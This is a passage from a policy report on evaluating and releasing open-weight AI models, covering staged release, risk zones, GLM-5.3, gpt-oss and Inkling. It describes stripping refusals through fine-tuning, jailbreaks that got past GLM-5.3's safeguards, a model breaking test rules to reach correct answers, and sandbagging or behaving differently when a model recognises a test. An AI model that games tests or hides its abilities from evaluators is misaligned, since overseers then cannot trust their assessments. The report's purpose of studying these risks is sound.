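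In a case like that, assigning responsibility afterwards is of little use, so protection depends on the two-part test. But a government is unlikely to have clear evidence about an unreleased model unless somebody has tested it. If testing is voluntary, a developer that does not look for dangers produces no evidence of any, and the model is released by default. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision currently rests on developers' judgment alone, with no shared standards. Buytaert assigns testing to developers and expects meaningful regulation, so he could accept mandatory tests without giving up his principle. He would still allow publication when the results were unclear, while a more cautious regulator would wait.

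*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by a writer who takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, defends letting the publication of open-weight models continue for now. It argues that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for a first disaster would be too late. In the essay's view, hacking does not meet that condition, because governments would step in after some billions of dollars in damage. Bioterrorism probably does not either, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a few deaths would bring a ban. A takeover by superintelligent AI does, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

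The author admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first as a warning. A ban imposed after a first disaster could prevent the release of more dangerous models, but it would come too late for those people had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if danger rises in small steps from one model to the next, and somebody would have to test each model before its release to find out whether it does.

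## The view that release should widen in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a few users access to a model, observes what they do with it, and admits more users once it has learned enough. Supporters want this to be the normal route for the most capable open-weight models. Assessment would continue at every step, and the developer would publish the weights last, if at all. Anthropic and Buytaert disagree about who should do most of the checking, but both largely treat publication as a single decision, made after the developer has tested the model and somebody else may have checked the tests.

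The case for staged release is that a developer can do very little with what it learns about a model after publishing the weights, whereas waiting a month too long loses it a month and perhaps some customers. Information about a model is therefore most useful while the weights are still private, and a staged release provides some of it sooner. NTIA worries that strong evidence of harm may appear only after a model is released. If thousands of people have already used the model on the developer's servers, some of that evidence will have arrived before the weights are published.

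The danger of a model also depends on conditions at the time of release. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs most web servers. If its developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers and defenders start looking for flaws at the same time. If the software's maintainers get the model a month earlier, they can find and fix the flaw, leaving less for attackers to find when the weights come out. A single test before release would miss this reduction in risk, because it measures only the model, which hasn't changed.

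The argument is strongest for software, where a fix may take days. It is much weaker for biology, where Amodei expects some defences to take years. Few developers would keep a model at an early stage of release for that long.

### From a few defenders to everyone

Thinking Machines, the start-up behind Inkling, set out the most detailed sequence of steps in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026. The company argues that defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but that widening access always lets in more people who might misuse it. It therefore proposes giving access first to the people most likely to reduce the danger.

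| Step | What the developer can learn | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders use the model on the developer's servers | Which weaknesses it finds in real systems | Filters, monitoring and the power to end access |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it, still on those servers | How well adapted versions detect and block attacks | The same, though fine-tuning makes worse misuse possible |
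| Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings | How its safeguards fail, and what it can do without them | Who takes part and on what terms, but little over any copy that leaves its servers |
| The public uses a monitored service | How people try to misuse it | Filters, monitoring and bans |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Only what people report or post in public | Nothing over copies already made |

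The first step has a precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their systems.

In hosted fine-tuning, users bring their own data and choose how to train the model, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Thinking Machines thinks this offers most of the benefits of openness with less risk than publishing the weights. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour this step. But fine-tuning does seem to help defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

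The company compares full access for researchers with crash-testing cars. It points out that researchers discovered how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. This is a good reason to give researchers full access, but much of that work used models that anyone could download. A developer that vetted researchers might not have admitted the people who made the discoveries.

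Under Thinking Machines' approach, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, rather than follow a fixed sequence of steps that ends in publication. A model could stay at one step indefinitely. The company published Inkling's weights after tests suggested that they would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

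### Assessment before, during and after

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 makes staged release part of a longer cycle of assessment. It matters partly because Z.ai, a leading developer, helped write it.

Tse and colleagues want assessment to begin before training. The developer would examine the planned training data and estimate what they call the safety gap, the difference between what a model can do with its safeguards intact and what it can do once they are removed. They cite research showing that the gap widens as models grow, so a developer should consider what a model could do without safeguards when deciding how large to make it. This is sensible, but it requires a forecast, and developers do not always forecast well. Z.ai reported in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, its flagship of August 2026, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than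 the company had expected.

Under this view, the developer makes two estimates once the model exists but before anyone outside can download it. The first is how dangerous the weights could become if someone skilled modified them. To find out, the developer and outside auditors attack the model by fine-tuning and editing it. The second is how much the release would add to what people can already do. The more it would add, the more scrutiny the model would get. A model that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below them would need only simplified checks.

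Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence after a model is published, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, altered copies that people post on public sites, and warnings shared between companies. This evidence may at least help the developer with its next model.

The authors also say when a developer must stop relying on an old assessment. It should test the affected parts again after any material change in:

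- the training data
- the post-training methods
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

The last item connects the tests to the stages. Moving from a hosted service to published weights changes how a model is released, so a developer following this rule would test again first, even if the model had not changed.

GLM-5.3 also shows why post-training belongs on the list. It uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further post-training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A developer that had carried over its assessment of GLM-5.2 because the base model was the same would have missed this increase. Much depends on what counts as "material", however. Tse and colleagues warn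 that small increases in risk can add up over several releases even when each looks acceptable alone, and they ask developers to review the trend periodically.

### Green, yellow and red

Under the framework, developers use the results of these assessments to place a model in one of three zones. They make an overall judgment based on the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people would run it and how well society could cope.

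In the **green zone**, the developer may publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects. A model qualifies only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions that others have stripped of their refusals or trained to do harm.

In the **yellow zone**, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can widen access gradually, admit only vetted researchers and auditors, approve particular uses, or offer a hosted service while it decides whether to release the weights.

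In the **red zone**, the developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again. A model enters this zone when it crosses a red line, an outcome the companion framework defines in advance as unacceptable, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats. If a model is found to belong in this zone after publication, the only remaining response is to strengthen defences around it.

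The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. For a closed model, yellow means checking users' identities, filtering requests and overseeing how customers deploy the model, and none of these controls applies to a downloaded copy. On a strict reading, then, a yellow model's weights should stay private until the model would count as green. But staged release is one of the yellow options, and it often ends with published weights. The idea is presumably that the risk will fall along the way. A developer in a hurry could still read the wording as permission to publish while the risk is yellow.

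### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai tried a staged release three months before the framework appeared. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is a sympathetic source, but nobody in the reporting names an earlier case.

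Selected security partners got GLM-5.3 first and evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through subscriptions and its paid service for software developers. It released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity skills, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

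According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so the restriction to verified users became much less effective on the day of publication, when everyone else could download the same model. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

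The licence does little to fill the gap. IT之家 reports that it requires a security review only for companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Almost no companies except the largest cloud providers meet those conditions. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licence terms offer much practical security, because people in China allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

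Outsiders cannot easily judge what the two weeks of evaluation achieved. The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives scores on 16 capability tests, including hacking, but no results from a safety evaluation. Readers cannot learn from it what Z.ai or its partners found when they attacked the model's safeguards, or what finding would have kept the weights private. Z.ai had also announced the approximate release date before the evaluation was complete. It could have postponed publication if the results were bad, but from the outside, the release appeared to depend more on the schedule than on the results.

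Z.ai's two-week safety delay was also short. Many Chinese developers wait about that long anyway, and a government assessment might have taken longer. CAISI, the US testing centre, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release. If it had started on GLM-5.3 at launch and taken as long, it would have finished about a week after the weights were public.

While the weights of its main model were still private, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms, where it was listed anonymously as Ox Alpha. A smaller model may well deserve a lighter process, but delaying the main model's release protects less if people can already download a closely related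 model.

Defenders gained something from early work with the models. Axios reports that on launch day Z.ai opened a disclosure site and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Supporters of staged release hope for such benefits, although most of that search must have happened before the two weeks began. Someone also has to write a fix for each flaw and get people to install it, which often takes longer than finding the flaw.

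### Models that might never reach the last step

In a 2025 report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access rather than successive stages. They would make a model only as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

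The authors borrow the idea of verified access from medical research. Scientists who want to use dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, or the UK Biobank must apply and meet security standards. These archives show that controlled access can support a great deal of research. But a leak of model weights would have different consequences, because a single researcher who posted them online would release the model to everyone, and the developer could not take it back. Writing in Transformer, the same authors concede that applying the principle to AI would require "careful new design". The sandbox avoids much of the danger of a leak because the weights stay on the provider's machines, but it gives researchers less freedom.

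Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would then go without them. Supporters of open weights are likely to resist this conclusion. Thinking Machines is more hopeful, since it expects better defences to make it possible to open models that were once too risky. Both could be right about different dangers. Patches can make a hacking model less harmful within months, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen might have to stay closed for much longer.

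The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that developers offer a model through controlled access for a period before publishing its weights, and publish them only if no substantial harm has emerged in that time. This would be easier for a small developer to follow than five steps with separate admissions. It also depends heavily on how long the period lasts and what the developer can observe during it.

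### Knowing when to move on

None of these proposals gives a developer a clear rule for when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines says it has yet to resolve what evidence should justify moving on, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should pause the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish criteria later. Tse and colleagues offer more structure, but they too rely on an overall judgment of the model and its surroundings.

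Without criteria, a developer can call almost any delay a stage, and it can justify moving on whenever it wants because some evidence will always look reassuring. The developer could partly fix this by saying at launch which findings would extend the current stage, then reporting whether it had found them. Z.ai could have done this for GLM-5.3 without changing its schedule.

Competition makes the problem worse. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, including tests of versions it had deliberately trained for malicious tasks. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to researchers from the Centre for Future Generations writing in Transformer. If a developer spends six months releasing a model in careful stages, a rival may publish an equally dangerous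 one in the meantime. The developer's caution would then have protected nobody, and the developer would have much less reason to be patient next time.

There can be good reasons to keep a stage short. Thinking Machines wants the steps to move quickly because AI improves so fast that lessons about defending against one model soon go out of date. Vetted access also excludes people with legitimate needs for as long as the stage lasts. But the developer is poorly placed to decide alone how short a stage should be, because it bears much of the commercial cost of waiting and little of the harm from publishing too soon.

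### Use of a guarded model

Even a long period of monitored public access shows only how people use a model while its filters and refusals are working and its operator may be watching. Thinking Machines hopes the evidence from this period will help it assess misuse that could appear once those controls are removed. It probably will for casual misuse, since people who try to generate scams on a hosted service will try the same on a private copy.

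Someone planning a serious attack has less reason to use the hosted service if the developer has promised to publish the weights in two weeks. The attacker can wait, then work in private with the refusals removed. A lack of observed misuse could therefore mean that few people want to misuse the model, that the filters stopped them, or that the most dangerous people are waiting, and the developer cannot easily tell which. Observed misuse is more informative. If people obtain dangerous help despite the filters, the model will almost certainly be more dangerous without them, and the developer has a strong reason to stop the release.

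*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic weakened the model's refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact. Records of customers using the guarded service could not have shown how that altered version would behave.

Hosted fine-tuning comes somewhat closer to open release because users can change the model's behaviour, but the provider still monitors them and can block what they do. Giving vetted researchers full access comes closest. They can deliberately remove the safeguards and measure how the model behaves without them, so their work is more a test of the model than an observation of how people use it. Before the weights are public, evidence about the model without safeguards has to come mainly from such tests.

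## What tests before release can and cannot show

In most tests before release, the tester prompts the model with questions or tasks and grades its responses. This gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt might reveal abilities that the test missed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can try every prompt, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Prompts also cannot show what the model could do after someone had changed its weights.

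A prompt test is better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that writes a working cyberattack during the test has that capability. If it refuses, or tries and fails, another prompt or further training might still produce the attack.

Worst-case testing, which the UK AI Security Institute favours, narrows this gap. Testers remove the model's refusals, train it in the skill they are worried about, give it useful tools and measure what it can do. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to carry several times the expected load.

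Their experiment shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. They took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and applied eight methods meant to make it forget biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. They measured the model's knowledge with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%.

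The original model scored 70%. One method lowered the score to 24%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 38%, but the best attack that altered the model raised it to 71%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone, when apparently all of it was still there. Six of the other seven methods also failed badly, with scores of 57% or more after the best alteration. The remaining method held the score to 36%, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently.

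This test covered one small model and one kind of question, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. Worst-case testing also has a milder form of the weakness in prompt testing. It shows the most that these testers could get out of the model, and someone with better data or more money might get more.

### How much refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and their colleagues at FAR.AI tried to measure how much a prompt test misses when a model's refusals are working. They studied ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

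Ideally they would have asked each model realistic questions about weapons and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measured two things separately instead. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science that a model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. They then multiplied the two:

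effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this figure for the model without safeguards, minus the same figure for the model as released.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise by about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90). The increase grows with model size because larger models answer more accurately once their safeguards are removed.

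For the models as released, the combined figure stayed roughly flat from 1 billion parameters to 405 billion, so a developer that tested only those versions would have seen no increase in danger with size. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone deciding whether to publish a large model.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would give too high a figure for a model that does well on harmless questions but badly on dangerous ones. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Some ways of removing the safeguards also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and one technique avoided it almost entirely.

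The safety gap also leaves out what a model could learn from further training in a dangerous skill, which is part of the worst case. It measures only what the model can already do once it stops refusing.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure both before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own most effective training techniques, which few real attackers would have.

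The team first produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its skill in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mixture of public, expert-written and artificial problems. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line, a browser and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

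The tests mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The biology tests also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
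|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how relevant to biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
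| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The released version scored zero on the test of long written answers because it always refused, which shows why the team didn't rely on that version. After fine-tuning, the model beat the human expert score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically for that weakness.

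Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Several other ways of improving its performance added at most four percentage points.

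Repeated attempts might have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a hospital's network.

The study concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. In cybersecurity, every model the team evaluated was well below High. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

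OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in its comparison, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But its training sets for gpt-oss were fairly small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software, and it did not try restoring the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might therefore have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

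OpenAI also left out self-improvement, the third danger its safety framework tracks, in which models help to build better models. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to the High level in this category and that modest extra training was unlikely to change this. That judgement may well have been right in August 2025, but OpenAI used it in place of a test. Amodei included automated research in his list of dangers in June 2026, so a developer that followed his plan would have to test for it.

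### Open-weight models since then

The gpt-oss study is now a poor guide to what open-weight models can do. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, could build complete working exploits (attacks that take advantage of a particular software flaw) on its own.

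According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench against the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention.

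*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and campaigns for mandatory testing. But twelve days earlier, CAISI had also rated the model highly, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

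OpenAI's team wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods. Their study is still a useful model of how to test, but its reassuring scores apply only to gpt-oss.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach in 2026 for Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. It says it ran internal tests, had outside testers assess the models, and used fine-tuning to try to estimate the worst case.

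The company ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including tasks in which a model acts through software tools. The third mixed harmful requests with innocent ones that resembled them, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results of all three were similar to those of other open-weight models.

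Four outside organisations got early access, each with its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that a model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage and an ability to tell when it is under test.

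This is a wider range than OpenAI's study covered. Apollo's part matters because a loss of control can happen without a malicious user. Thinking Machines reports that none of the testers found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Testers who examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

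To test the worst case, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines based its decision to publish mainly on a comparison with existing models, a method that has its own problems. It argued that neither of its models went beyond the dangerous capabilities already available, that people could already download equally strong or stronger models, and that defenders were already dealing with those models. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. This was sensible, because criminals may find one model easier to use than another with the same test score.

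The published account is less informative than OpenAI's. It gives no scores for the altered versions, so readers cannot see how close the comparisons were. The company says those versions were trained to comply but describes no extra training in hacking or biology. If there was none, the test mainly measured what Inkling could do once it stopped refusing, and an attacker willing to pay for specialist training might do better. The omission probably mattered little for Inkling, which was not among the strongest models, but it would be serious for a model near the frontier.

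### How rarely developers do this

Both companies did more than most open-weight developers. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that the main open-weight developers had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but reported neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5 that covered subjects such as fraud and pornography. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

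Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Inkling has since become another example, but such reports still seem rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND in May, argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks particular to open weights. It proposes ways to evaluate open-weight models in proportion to those risks, then examines 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none.

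Developers may run tests that they never publish. Governments, customers and other developers who want to compare their models with this one cannot take account of tests they don't know about.

Outsiders do some of the missing assessment after release. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, got at least three outside assessments. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. It cautions that its safeguard tests used only prompts, so they provide little evidence about copies that people run themselves.

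The safety non-profit SaferAI similarly put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

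In SaferAI's tests, refusals kept the tester from finding out how capable Claude was, at least in hacking. GLM-5.2 did not refuse, so removing refusals would have added little to its scores. Further training might have added more.

Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and tested it on self-contained technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on the self-contained tasks, solving three that required it to chain several steps and change course after an initial failure.

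The three assessments broadly support one another, but their scores can't be combined into a single measure of danger because they used different tasks. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where a patchwork of evaluations is hard to compare or trust. They also worry that without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations but fail against real attacks.

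### How quickly a result goes out of date

Even a thorough assessment describes a model on one date, with the training data and tools that existed then. Other people can keep improving an open-weight model for years. For example, *CyberFactory* (2026), a study published in August, describes OpenAegis, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with specialist training in cybersecurity. The training raised the model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, from 29.6% to 58.1%. This was higher than the scores of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, which are both larger models.

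OpenAI found that specialist training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but named the limited size and variety of its training data as a weakness. *CyberFactory* tried training on many more examples drawn from real software. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer should not assume from OpenAI's result that later training will add little. They do not contradict each other, because they used different models, data and tests.

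Someone adapting a model does not need to change its weights. The same researchers gave GLM-5.2 a set of instructions on how to analyse software for vulnerabilities. Without them, it solved 43.3% of the CyberGym tasks with an hour for each. With them, it solved 46.5% in 15 minutes each. The gain in score is modest, but the time saved would matter to anyone searching a large amount of code. A developer that tested GLM-5.2 before those instructions existed could not have measured their effect.

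Conclusions about open-weight models in general can go out of date even faster. In July 2026, US and UK government testers jointly tried Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's weights came out the following month, and Anthropic's results on the same benchmark were evidence against that conclusion.

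The practical response is to repeat the tests, as Tse and colleagues recommend after any material change. If the model has already been published, evaluators can at least use a new result to warn defenders.

### Budgets, cheating and models that recognise tests

A test result also depends on the tester's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which the UK AI Security Institute found higher success rates on hacking tasks with larger budgets. A model that fails within an hour might succeed within a day, and a serious attacker may be willing to keep trying that long, so a tester who stops early will underestimate the danger. A score is also hard to interpret if the budget isn't stated.

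Worst-case tests cost more because the tester has to pay for training as well as for running the model. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to try every attack. Even one type of fine-tuning can vary in its data, length and settings, and a safeguard that survives one version may fail against another. Compressing or merging models can also weaken safeguards, and researchers have studied these changes much less than fine-tuning. A test before release covers only the original model, and nobody has yet found a practical way to test the thousands of adapted versions.

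Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular tested the model in October 2026, it completed some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A correct answer found by a forbidden route does not prove that the model has the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in the gpt-oss study by blocking websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles, and it saw no cheating. Cheating is also a concern in itself, because a model that ignores the rules of a test might ignore a deployer's rules too.

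A model that can recognise a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo looked for this awareness in Inkling, but Thinking Machines reports one overall conclusion for all four testers, so readers can't tell how often, if ever, Inkling recognised a test. Fine-tuning may offer some protection against sandbagging, because training that rewards success should push a model to use skills it would otherwise hold back, but this works only for the skills testers think to train. Fine-tuning helps less with tests of conduct, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

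A small budget or a sandbagging model makes the danger look smaller, while cheating can make a skill look greater than it is, and these errors do not simply cancel out. Testers can reduce them by reporting how long each attempt lasted, reading through the model's work as well as its final answers, and continuing until further effort stops improving the score. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. But even when a score stops improving, other methods that the testers didn't try might still raise it.

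### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI chose which dangers to test in gpt-oss, set the level that would count as High, picked the models for comparison and decided that the result was good enough. SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests, and other outsiders gave feedback, but none could stop the release. Thinking Machines gave outsiders a larger role, but it still chose them, summarised their findings and made the final decision.

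Involving the developer still has advantages. OpenAI could use training methods and data that most auditors do not have, so it may have come closer to the worst case than an outsider would have. Publishing the weights also gives a developer some reason to be honest, because anyone can test the model later and show that the assessment was wrong. The developer of a closed model has less of this incentive, because outsiders can study only the version it lets them use.

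Outsiders can check worst-case tests less well than ordinary ones. OpenAI kept its altered version of gpt-oss private and described the training only in outline, so as not to help attackers. This precaution was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly. Auditors with the confidential access that Brundage and colleagues propose could have examined the altered model before gpt-oss was released.

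## Whether protections built in during training last

If OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had shown that an attacker could turn it into a serious biological threat, OpenAI could have kept the weights private or delayed their release while defenders prepared, but it could not easily have made the finished model safer to publish. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and refusals and "unlearning" (training a model to forget something) have proved easy to reverse when added after training.

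*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, sorts these limits by whether they act on the training data, on the weights during training, or on the system around the finished model. Limits on the data should last longest because, as Tse and colleagues argue, nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

This affects when assessment has to start. If the only protections that survive publication come from choices made before training, a reviewer who first sees the finished model can approve or reject its release but cannot add lasting protection. The developer could retrain the model, but Casper and colleagues warn that bad data selection may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the remedy may be to start from scratch. A developer that has just paid for such a run has a strong reason to publish anyway. A reviewer who saw the data plan before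 training could ask for changes without the developer having to pay for a second run.

The argument depends on early protections lasting. The evidence that they do is fairly good for biological knowledge in small models, but much weaker for hacking.

### How data filtering works

Data filtering means removing dangerous documents before a model trains on them. A training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues dealt with this by using a cheap check first and a more careful one second:

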